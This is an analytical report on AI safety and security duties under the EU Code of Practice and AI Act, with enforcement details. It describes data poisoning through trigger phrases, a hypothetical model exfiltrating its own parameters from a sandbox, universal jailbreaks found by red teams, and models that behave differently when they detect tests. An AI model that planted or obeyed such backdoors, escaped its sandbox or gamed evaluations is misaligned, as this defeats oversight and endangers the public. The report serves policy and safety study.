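Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists it among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software. For example, an attacker could target the chatbot that mustn't reveal the endings of detective novels by publishing thousands of web pages on which a certain nonsense phrase always comes just before the murderer's name. If the developer trains on those pages, the chatbot may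 reveal the ending whenever it reads the phrase. Red-teamers would probably miss this, because they'd have no reason to type the phrase.

Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to check training data for "indications of tampering" as a protection against insiders. But developers collect much of their data from the public web, where outsiders can poison it without breaking into any systems, so the check should cover tampering by outsiders too.

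Training datasets are too large for people to check for tampering by reading them. Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens come to nearly 12 trillion words, which would take about 440,000 people a year to read, working full time at 250 words a minute. If software flagged a millionth of the text as suspicious, one person could read that in about five months, but software flags only the kinds of tampering its programmers thought of. The Code's wording seems to allow for this, since it requires the company to look for signs of tampering but doesn't require it to prove that the data is clean.

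The Code also covers self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based on the third draft of the Code, describes a hypothetical case in which a model finds weaknesses in the system that hosts it and uses them to get its parameters out. Other people, or the model itself, could then run copies without the developer's safeguards.

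The required defence is a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). The model can run code there without reaching the rest of the network. A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities may find some in its sandbox, so the company's tests for cyber offence should also inform its security. Isolation can also make an AI agent less useful, since it often needs the internet and other tools to do its job, and each connection is a possible way out. OpenAI's agents were supposedly isolated when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Output limits and copying alerts provide a second barrier, because they work the same way whether a person or a model attempts the theft.

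### RAND's five security levels

People often discuss a developer's security using the five levels from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. RAND defines each level by the attacks a system can probably withstand.

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Example of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | A skilled hacker who tries the same trick on many companies |
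| SL3 | Attacks by organised criminals and insiders | A disgruntled employee with access to the parameters |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | An intelligence agency that runs more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A leading cyber power determined to get this particular model |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels meant to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. Every Security Goal under the Code must cover insiders and professional criminals, so developers have to aim for roughly the protection SL3 describes.

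The methods in Appendix 4 come from several of RAND's security levels. RAND puts multi-factor login at SL1, bug bounties at SL2, hardened interfaces at SL3 and confidential computing at SL4. But SL3 also includes two independent layers of security, decoy systems that expose intruders, and suppliers as secure as the company itself, none of which Appendix 4 mentions. A company could therefore use every method in the appendix and still fall short of SL3, though it might then also fall short of its own Security Goal.

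### Should the Code have named a level?

The March 2025 *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have committed signatories to meeting "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and moving on to higher goals such as SL4 or SL5. The final text kept the draft's description of the attackers to defend against but dropped the SL3 label. It mentions RAND's study only as an example of guidance with which a company can compare its security mitigations in the Model Report. The chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's web edition, but they don't explain this change.

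A named security level makes companies easier to compare. RAND warns that organisations left to define their own needs can reach wildly different ideas of good security. These differences matter because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company. A named level also gives the AI Office a standard to check against, and it makes it harder for a company to cut its security budget when a competitor does.

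On the other hand, RAND presents its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects them to need corrections. A company that has to satisfy a fixed list may neglect dangers that aren't on it. RAND's levels also cover only the theft of parameters, not the poisoning of training data, so a company could reach SL3 and remain open to sabotage.

Naming a level above SL3 would have been even harder. RAND's experts largely agreed on what criminals can do but disagreed much more about what states can do. In METR's template, a company promises SL4 or better before it develops a model that can automate much of AI research, but the template also says that such measures "have not yet been developed".

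The final Code no longer names SL3, but it keeps most of the benefit of doing so because it defines outside attackers specifically and requires the security goal to cover insiders. Dropping the explicit reference to SL4 and SL5 probably matters more. Each signatory now has to decide for itself when its models have become valuable enough for a state to target, and it has a financial interest in deciding late. The chairs suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, and those reviews would be an opportunity to specify when signatories must protect their models against states.

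The third draft also protected "associated assets", meaning training code, training data and algorithmic insights (techniques that make models better or cheaper to train). The final text narrows the duty considerably. Commitment 6 covers models and their physical infrastructure, and associated assets appear only in the glossary. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of insights could train a comparable model with about an eighth of the compute.

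But there is a practical reason to leave insights out, which is that they are harder to protect than parameters. Parameters are one large file, whereas an employee can reveal an insight in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can protect insights against criminals and insiders without reorganising much. Protecting them against states would require isolated facilities, limits on researchers' travel and perhaps government help. An EU code could hardly have demanded that of American companies.

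### The exemption for models weaker than a public one

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief could download the more capable model for free.

The exemption is harder to apply when models have different strengths. Suppose a competitor publishes a model that beats Sollund's on general benchmarks, but its developer removed most of the biology from the training data. In an uplift study, it improves volunteers' scores by 5 points, while Sollund's improves them by 16. Sollund's model is weaker overall, but it's the better one to steal for anyone planning a biological attack. The exemption doesn't specify which "capabilities" count. Since the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, Sollund probably isn't exempt. Sollund also can't qualify by combining one public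 model's biology capabilities with another's hacking skills, because the Code's comparison is between single model versions.

The exemption makes each company's duty depend on what others publish. When someone releases a very capable open model, Commitment 6 immediately stops requiring companies to protect weaker closed models. The exemption resembles the marginal-risk clauses that the AI Office wants signatories to use only in exceptional cases, but it is easier to defend, since a stolen model adds little risk when anyone can already download a better one.

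This works for theft but not for tampering. If an intruder plants a hidden flaw in the closed model that a hospital's software runs on, a better model being available elsewhere doesn't help the hospital. Yet the exemption removes all of Commitment 6, including the check for poisoned data. The Act's own cybersecurity duty has no such exception, so an exempt company would be unwise to drop its protection against sabotage.

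If a thief posts a model's stolen parameters online, anyone can download them. On a literal reading, the developer then no longer has to protect that model, and every weaker model is exempt too. This odd result fits RAND's view that securing particular copies of a public model has no value. The leak doesn't excuse the poor security that led to it, and the developer would have to report the breach to the AI Office.

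### Which duties remain for open-weight models

A provider that publishes its model's parameters must protect them until publication. Commitment 6 then stops applying to the published version, but it still covers versions the provider keeps back, such as a helpful-only version used for testing. That version is worth stealing because it can be as capable as the public one and a thief wouldn't have to remove its refusals. It qualifies for the exemption only if it is less capable than some public model.

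The Code's other commitments continue after publication. The provider must watch for misuse, report serious incidents and update its Model Report if its reasons for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold. For example, the provider may have to redo its risk assessment if someone else publishes a fine-tuned version that helps with weapons.

If the Code requires a provider to withdraw a model whose parameters it has published, the provider can take down the download page, but people who already have the model will keep it. The safety margin before release therefore has to allow for years of better attacks. As a compromise, the provider can use one of the Code's example safety mitigations, which is to offer the model only through its own service at first, see how people misuse it, and publish the parameters later.

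Publishing a model's parameters also creates a risk that Commitment 6 doesn't cover. An intruder could replace the official file with a poisoned copy, which every firm would then download. By its wording, the commitment ends once the parameters are public, so any argument that developers must guard the download page has to rest on Article 55 itself.

### What companies say about their own security

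METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every developer policy METR had studied by August 2024 included a commitment to secure model parameters, with more dangerous models protected against more sophisticated thieves. It is much harder to find out how much progress developers have made on this.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares five developers' published frameworks with the Code. Anthropic came closest to claiming a definite security level. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, a level on its own scale that differs from RAND's SL3. The ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers it covers and which it doesn't, much as Measure 6.1 requires. But the institute found the safeguards required by the standard too general to check, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy they come from.

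Google's framework refers to security levels "generally aligned" with RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4, but it doesn't commit to particular measures because Google expects them to change. OpenAI's framework gives only illustrative examples of security controls. In the institute's summaries, Meta's and xAI's safeguards are mostly measures such as filters and safety training, and neither company names the attackers it wants to keep out. The institute looked for frameworks from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba but found none.

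These documents describe what companies intend to do, so comparing them can't show whether any company has done it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate, apparently of the level developers have reached, because this is "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also says that some parameters are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become rarer. RAND's list for SL2 allows parameters only on servers, so a developer that keeps them on laptops would fail one of the simpler requirements, well below SL3.

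The evidence for 2026 is hardly better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers "might already be" using the measures that protect insights at the lower levels. This is an informed guess, and nobody inspected the companies to confirm it.

The AI Office is in a better position than the public to check a company's security claims. A signatory's Model Report must set out its Security Goal, its security mitigations and how they meet the goal, and include any reports from outside security reviews that confidentiality agreements allow. The public version can leave out whatever would help an attacker, which is sensible but means that outsiders can't check the company's claims. Another RAND report, on how the United States could strengthen AI developers' security, looked at the rules for nuclear, chemical and health care companies. It lists four things that make such rules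 work: clear requirements, verification, enforcement and capable institutions. Under the Code, verification depends on the AI Office, because a signatory that considers its own security team good enough doesn't have to let anyone else review its work.

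## Can current tests show that safeguards are robust enough?

Under the Code, a signatory's decision to release a dangerous model can depend almost entirely on the model's safeguards, so the signatory needs good evidence that they are robust. Tests are good at finding holes in safeguards but much worse at showing that few remain.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a chatbot, and every attempt fails. The true success rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

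(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of such attempts succeed. When no attempt succeeds, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Even a rate of 0.1% doesn't stop an attacker who can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

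1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. To hold this attacker to a 5% chance overall, the rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 20,000, and showing that would take nearly 60,000 clean attempts.

The true success rate of attacks can be above a company's limit even when the rate observed in testing is below it. When Sollund, the invented company in the worked case, tested its improved safeguards, 2 of 400 attempts succeeded. That is 0.5%, and the company's limit is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.6%. Sollund should have used the upper bound here, as it did in its uplift study.

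These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Attackers learn from each refusal and change their next attempt. An attacker who finds a working jailbreak can also post it on a forum for others to use. The testers' attempts aren't independent either. If their 300 attempts are variations on ten ideas, they may provide little more evidence than ten attempts would, and ten attempts without a successful jailbreak only give an upper bound of about 26% on the success rate.

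The arithmetic leaves out some of the provider's advantages. The provider can suspend an account long before the thousandth try. Some kinds of harm also require many successes in a row. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with the model in July, serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each of 100 exchanges, and each jailbreak has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all 100 work is about 1 in 38,000.

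A universal jailbreak removes this second advantage. It works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned, so the attacker only needs to find it once. That is why expert red-teamers mostly look for universal jailbreaks.

### What the public benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Computers can mark 60,000 benchmark answers overnight, whereas experts can't easily make that many attempts. Developers already publish many benchmark scores, so it would be convenient if these could also serve as evidence under the Code.

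*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines whether current tests can show that safeguards are robust enough. It covers five benchmarks selected from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects.

Prandi and colleagues took their categories from the Code, using 13 capabilities and nine propensities that it lists as things that can contribute to systemic risk. Human experts first sorted a sample of 597 questions into these categories. Three language models then did the same, and the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement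 and 0 is no better than chance.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

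The table leaves out some categories, and a question can count in more than one row. No questions covered whether a model would collude or conflict with other AI models.

The Code doesn't link its categories to its four specified risks, so Prandi and colleagues used their own judgement to group them. By their count, 88.2% of the questions are relevant to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN risks, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The 88.2% is far too high, because it includes all the questions on hallucination and bias. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test manipulation directly.

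Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that their study left out benchmarks for coding and mathematics, as well as the specialised and often confidential tests that developers run with outside evaluators. The zeros therefore don't mean that nobody tests for loss of control. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports results on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, and it also tested whether the model could speed up AI research. The study does show that a company couldn't meet its duties with the general benchmarks that developers like to quote. These benchmarks also mostly measure what a model knows or gets wrong, so a good score is very weak evidence that the safeguards would withstand an attack.

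### Average and worst-case scores

More recently, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) took 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks made for safety research, sorted them by the Code's four specified risks and used them to test 18 models (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*). The results appeared in September 2026 on a website where anyone can trace a model's grade to the benchmarks behind it.

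Each model first gets the question as published. It then gets four versions that change the wording, tone or framing, or press it to reconsider, while the request stays equally harmful. Finally, the question appears inside an invented work situation, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish the task. Only the altered versions count towards the score, because the published question may have been in a model's training data.

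Visitors to the site can choose between an average and a worst-case score. A model that scores 90 on four versions of a question and 40 on the fifth has an average of 80 but a worst case of 40. When Emmerson and colleagues switched from averages to worst cases, the scores of the 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points. The worst case is more relevant to misuse because an attacker can choose the wording. A signatory that reports only averages could make its model look better to the AI Office than it is.

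Part of this drop would probably appear even if the wording made no difference, because the lowest of five noisy scores tends to be lower than their average. The alterations were also imperfect. A human rater judged that 83% of the sampled versions still tested the same harm as the original, and the share was lowest for manipulation.

The pipeline also can't replace human attackers, because its versions are fixed in advance, whereas a person can read a refusal and think of a better attack. Emmerson and colleagues don't claim to measure legal compliance, but some readers may take a grade as a measure of it. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

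### What expert attackers find

Expert red-teamers still bypass safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of work with most of the leading developers, Davies reported universal jailbreaks for every leading model tested, though he said developers had made such attacks much harder to find.

According to OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. It took experts six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify that the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside red teams had also found serious jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified.

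OpenAI described the safeguards for the next model, GPT-5.6, as its most robust yet. The institute tested them in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

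The institute's testers had help that a criminal wouldn't have. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the filters had classified each message. A real attacker would probably need longer, but nobody can tell from these results how much longer. An attacker may also be able to spend months on the task.

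OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a common AI chip. It tested the best jailbreak on a benchmark of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made improvements.

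The fall from 10% to zero is progress, but it applies only to that jailbreak, and OpenAI itself thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. The company's monitoring also misses some cases. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, it flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. It probably does better on ordinary traffic, where fewer cases are borderline.

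A strong result against attackers also isn't enough, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Useful tests therefore include harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But its rate of safe answers to the most dangerous biology requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

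GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, appears to be a clear improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With an 8.5% failure rate, someone making ten independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer, though filters and monitoring might stop them. OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly more robust over longer tasks, based on internal and external testing.

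OpenAI designed the refusal test and published the result, so the figure isn't comparable with a refusal rate from Google or Anthropic. Davies's finding suggests that the other leading developers have the same weakness, but it doesn't show which developer has the strongest safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave differently with customers. For example, if it refused 99% of dangerous requests when it detected a test but only 90% otherwise, the test would show a 1% failure rate when the real rate was 10%. The Code's rules on elicitation mostly guard against scores that are too low, but a score that is too good is the more dangerous error when testing safeguards.

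OpenAI looks for this problem by having another model search GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning for passages where Sol considers how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI calls this "metagaming". Sol did it more than GPT-5.5 across a set of alignment tests, especially on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI suggests treating such results like those of a test whose questions were in the training data.

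The effect can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A model might refuse a request because it thinks someone is grading it, or act carelessly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. Evaluators can't correct the score without knowing which happened.

They also can't be sure of spotting the problem, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. In some tests, Sol's comments about grading became rarer during training. It may have thought about grading less, or only written about it less. When asked to shape its written reasoning, Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. These rates are still very low, but if they keep rising, reading a model's reasoning will become a less reliable check.

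One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this and has the new model write a new final answer. Sol hardly ever mentioned grading in these replays. The replays also let OpenAI estimate how often rare failures would occur in ordinary use, such as 8.6 answers per 100,000 that would break its harassment policy. But most ChatGPT users aren't attempting jailbreaks, so the replays provide little evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker.

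This problem probably affects filters less, because a filter that only sorts messages into allowed and forbidden ones is unlikely to behave differently in a test. It therefore mostly concerns the refusals trained into the model.

### Tests without the filters customers have

OpenAI's main jailbreak scores for GPT-5.6 come from testing the model without the product's full set of safeguards. Sol scored about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI says the test covers one layer of protection and calls the results "directional rather than definitive". The scores underestimate how well ChatGPT is protected, but they come closer to showing the protection a thief would face with a stolen copy of the model.

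Testing each layer separately can reveal that they miss the same requests, as with Sollund's filter and refusal training. If two safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous requests, 4% of those requests get past both when the failures are unrelated, but 20% do when both safeguards miss the same ones. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely.

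During earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes and helpful-only models, and switched off some protections so that testers could probe individual parts. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a jailbreak that works with a filter switched off may fail in the product.

Protection varies even within the finished product. The two larger GPT-5.6 models have classifiers that monitor their internal activity for signs of a harmful answer, but the smallest does not. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers looser restrictions and can impose tighter ones on suspicious accounts. It also keeps changing the safeguards after release. A test result therefore applies to one model, one kind of account and one point in time. If a Model Report gives a success rate without these details, the AI Office lacks information it needs to interpret that rate.

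### No shared protocol for attacking safeguards

Article 55 requires evaluations to follow "standardised protocols", but no harmonised standard provides them. Governments have started to agree on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 the network published best practices for outside evaluators, but its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* leaves out safeguard testing and red-teaming, even where these can be automated.

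The network's guidance covers automated tests of capabilities, which are the least relevant to whether safeguards hold. They are a reasonable place to start, because new evaluators will probably run them first and it is easier to agree on how to do them well. The guidance excludes safeguard testing, human uplift studies and tests of AI agents. It recommends guides by other organisations for the last two, but none for safeguard testing, which the network may cover in a later publication.

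The requirement for "standardised protocols" leaves each provider to write its own procedure for attacking safeguards. Two companies can each follow its own procedure consistently and still produce results that nobody can compare. One might report how many hours experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, and the other the percentage of requests its model refused.

Standardising how hard testers try and what they report would be more useful than a shared list of attacks, which would help only until developers trained their models to resist everything on it. The standard would cover the testers' skills, working hours and access, the version they attacked, who chose the forbidden requests, and whether they tried again after the company had fixed the first problems. Testing laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes a safe resists an expert with tools.

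Working time is an imperfect measure too. The six hours for GPT-5.5 came from one team, which may have been lucky. The institute's results for GPT-5.6 also came "within hours", but its testers had detailed inside information, so the similar time doesn't show that the safeguards hadn't improved. Several teams working separately with the same access would give a range instead of a single number.

### Is the best available method enough?

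Developers can reply that the law requires them to use the best available methods and keep improving them. They can also argue that nobody can prove a model has no jailbreaks, so requiring that proof would stop them from releasing any useful model.

This is a good answer for the duty to test. A provider has done what point (a) of Article 55 requires if it gives skilled testers enough time and access, records what they find and fixes it. That remains true even if someone finds a new jailbreak the following week. Testing and fixing also make models safer. OpenAI's improvements, for example, stopped one jailbreak. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can keep making such improvements after release.

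But the reply doesn't settle whether the model is safe enough to release. To release it, a signatory also needs robust safeguards and an acceptable level of risk. If the best available testers find a universal jailbreak in every round, the safeguards don't hold against those testers, however good the testing is, and the signatory needs some other reason to consider the risk acceptable.

OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 couldn't carry out a complete cyberattack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI also argues that causing severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, with safeguards along the way, so one jailbreak won't necessarily lead to disaster. This is a legitimate argument under the Code, and I find it fairly persuasive for a model with those limits. It gets weaker as models become able to do more of an attack alone, because the case for release then depends more on the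 safeguards.

The promise to keep improving safeguards helps least with open-weight models, because the provider can't update the copies people have downloaded. The provider has to be satisfied with its evidence that the safeguards are robust enough by the time it publishes the parameters.

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can rely less on safeguards that nobody can show to be strong enough by limiting who can use some of the model's capabilities. OpenAI, for example, reserves its models' most sensitive cyber and biology capabilities for users it has vetted. This doesn't make a jailbreak less likely to work, but it reduces the number of people who can try one on the least restricted version.

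## How is the Commission enforcing these duties?

The European Commission can check a provider's decision that its safeguards are good enough to release a model and, since 2 August 2026, can punish a bad decision. So far it has mostly asked questions. By early December 2026 there was no sign that it had fined a provider, formally found that one had broken the rules, or ordered one to change or withdraw a model.

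The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and keep its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. In an answer on its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice. It held these dialogues during the year before it had any enforcement powers, and said it would intensify them afterwards.

### The formal powers, from questions to recall

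The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. It can ask a provider for its documentation and for anything else it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, list the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office already has signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports, so it can use a request to ask about anything missing from them.

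If the answers aren't sufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the provider must give them access. This matters most when the Commission and the provider disagree about facts. If Sollund, the invented company, reported that only 0.5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, the AI Office could check that figure by attempting jailbreaks itself.

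etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German outlet Heise, says the Commission was building its own secure test environments in September and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The companies seem to have given this access voluntarily, since nobody has reported an Article 92 evaluation.

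Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. According to Cornelißen, a structured dialogue usually comes first. There the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. For instance, a company might promise to keep a hacking tool switched off for unvetted customers until it has fixed a filter.

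Withdrawing an open-weight model from the market can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Withdrawal also wouldn't affect a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, because that model isn't on the market.

### How large a fine can be

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission doesn't have to exhaust its other powers first. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers to a request, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

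| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at €500 million of turnover. Below that, €15 million is the higher limit, so the maximum fine is a much larger share of turnover for a small developer than for a big one. For the company with €20 billion of turnover, the maximum of €600 million is about 11 days of sales.

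These are maximums, and the actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover mentioned in some news stories apply to other parts of the Act.

The Commission is willing to fine large American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, another EU law, according to etailment. Article 101 of the AI Act would allow a fine that size only for a company with a turnover of at least nearly €30 billion. A company that expects to earn more than 3% of its turnover from launching early might treat the fine as a business cost, but losing the EU market would be harder to absorb.

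### Advisers, whistleblowers and complaints

The AI Office has outside scientific help. The Scientific Panel, which can alert the Commission to risky models, held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it and Nicolas Moës is a vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. His work includes helping the Office test and evaluate models.

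Evaluations can't reveal everything that happens inside a company, so the Office also launched three reporting tools:

- The whistleblower tool is for people who work with a provider and want to report a possible violation securely.
- A separate channel is for downstream providers, the firms that build products on somebody else's model. Article 89 gives them a right to complain about the model's provider.
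- The complaint tool is open to anyone, but it covers providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model.

The Office promises to treat all three kinds of report confidentially. A well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry, according to Mondaq, but a complaint is not proof by itself.

The whistleblower tool could be the most useful of these for testing and security, because employees can see a failed test or an unprotected copy of the parameters that a Model Report omits. None of the tools fits an outside researcher who finds traces of an unreleased model on the internet, because that person neither works with the provider nor builds on its model, and the complaint tool covers AI systems, not models. Such researchers can still write to the Office, but the gap matters because they uncovered two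 of the incidents described below.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests almost certainly on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and his firm represents providers of general-purpose models, so he was close to the process. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August. That report followed an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, who said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

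Virkkunen described two sets of questions. The first set, on safety and security, covered:

- how providers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The second set asked how companies comply with the copyright rules. According to Euractiv, it went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Arab 48 instead linked the figure of more than 30 companies to safety and security.

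Euractiv's version is more convincing because it comes from an interview with the commissioner responsible, and Mondaq's matches it. Mätzler's account may explain the confusion. He writes that providers of models with systemic risk received *additional* questions about Article 55, which suggests that some companies got both sets. The number 30 is therefore a poor guide to how many companies are in the Act's upper tier.

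It is less clear whether a company had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that for AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, a company may leave a simple request unanswered but risks a fine for an incorrect or misleading answer. For models, Mondaq describes fines for ignoring a request and mentions no exception for simple ones. Euractiv writes that a company is legally required to answer, but that the Commission has to send a second request before it can fine the company for not answering.

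The Commission's answer on its Service Desk lists the power but doesn't address this point. Euractiv's version best fits the title of the letters. On that reading, the first letter obliges a company to answer, and the Commission can punish an untrue answer immediately but can punish silence only after the second letter. Few companies would gain from waiting for the second letter, since silence also gives the Commission a reason to evaluate the model.

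In August the AI Office only asked about external evaluators. In November Virkkunen called using external experts an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Meta and other companies outside the Code could still dispute this, but they now know what the Commission expects.

### When a provider must report an incident

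Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
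- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and fits models poorly. It covers only events that cause harm, so it excludes a case where a model escapes its test environment and operates on the internet for a week without damaging anything.

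Commitment 9 of the Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for signatories. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including a cyberattack or the theft of its parameters | 5 days |
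| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days after that. The second row matters most here because it covers cyberattacks without requiring the company to classify the damage as harm to property.

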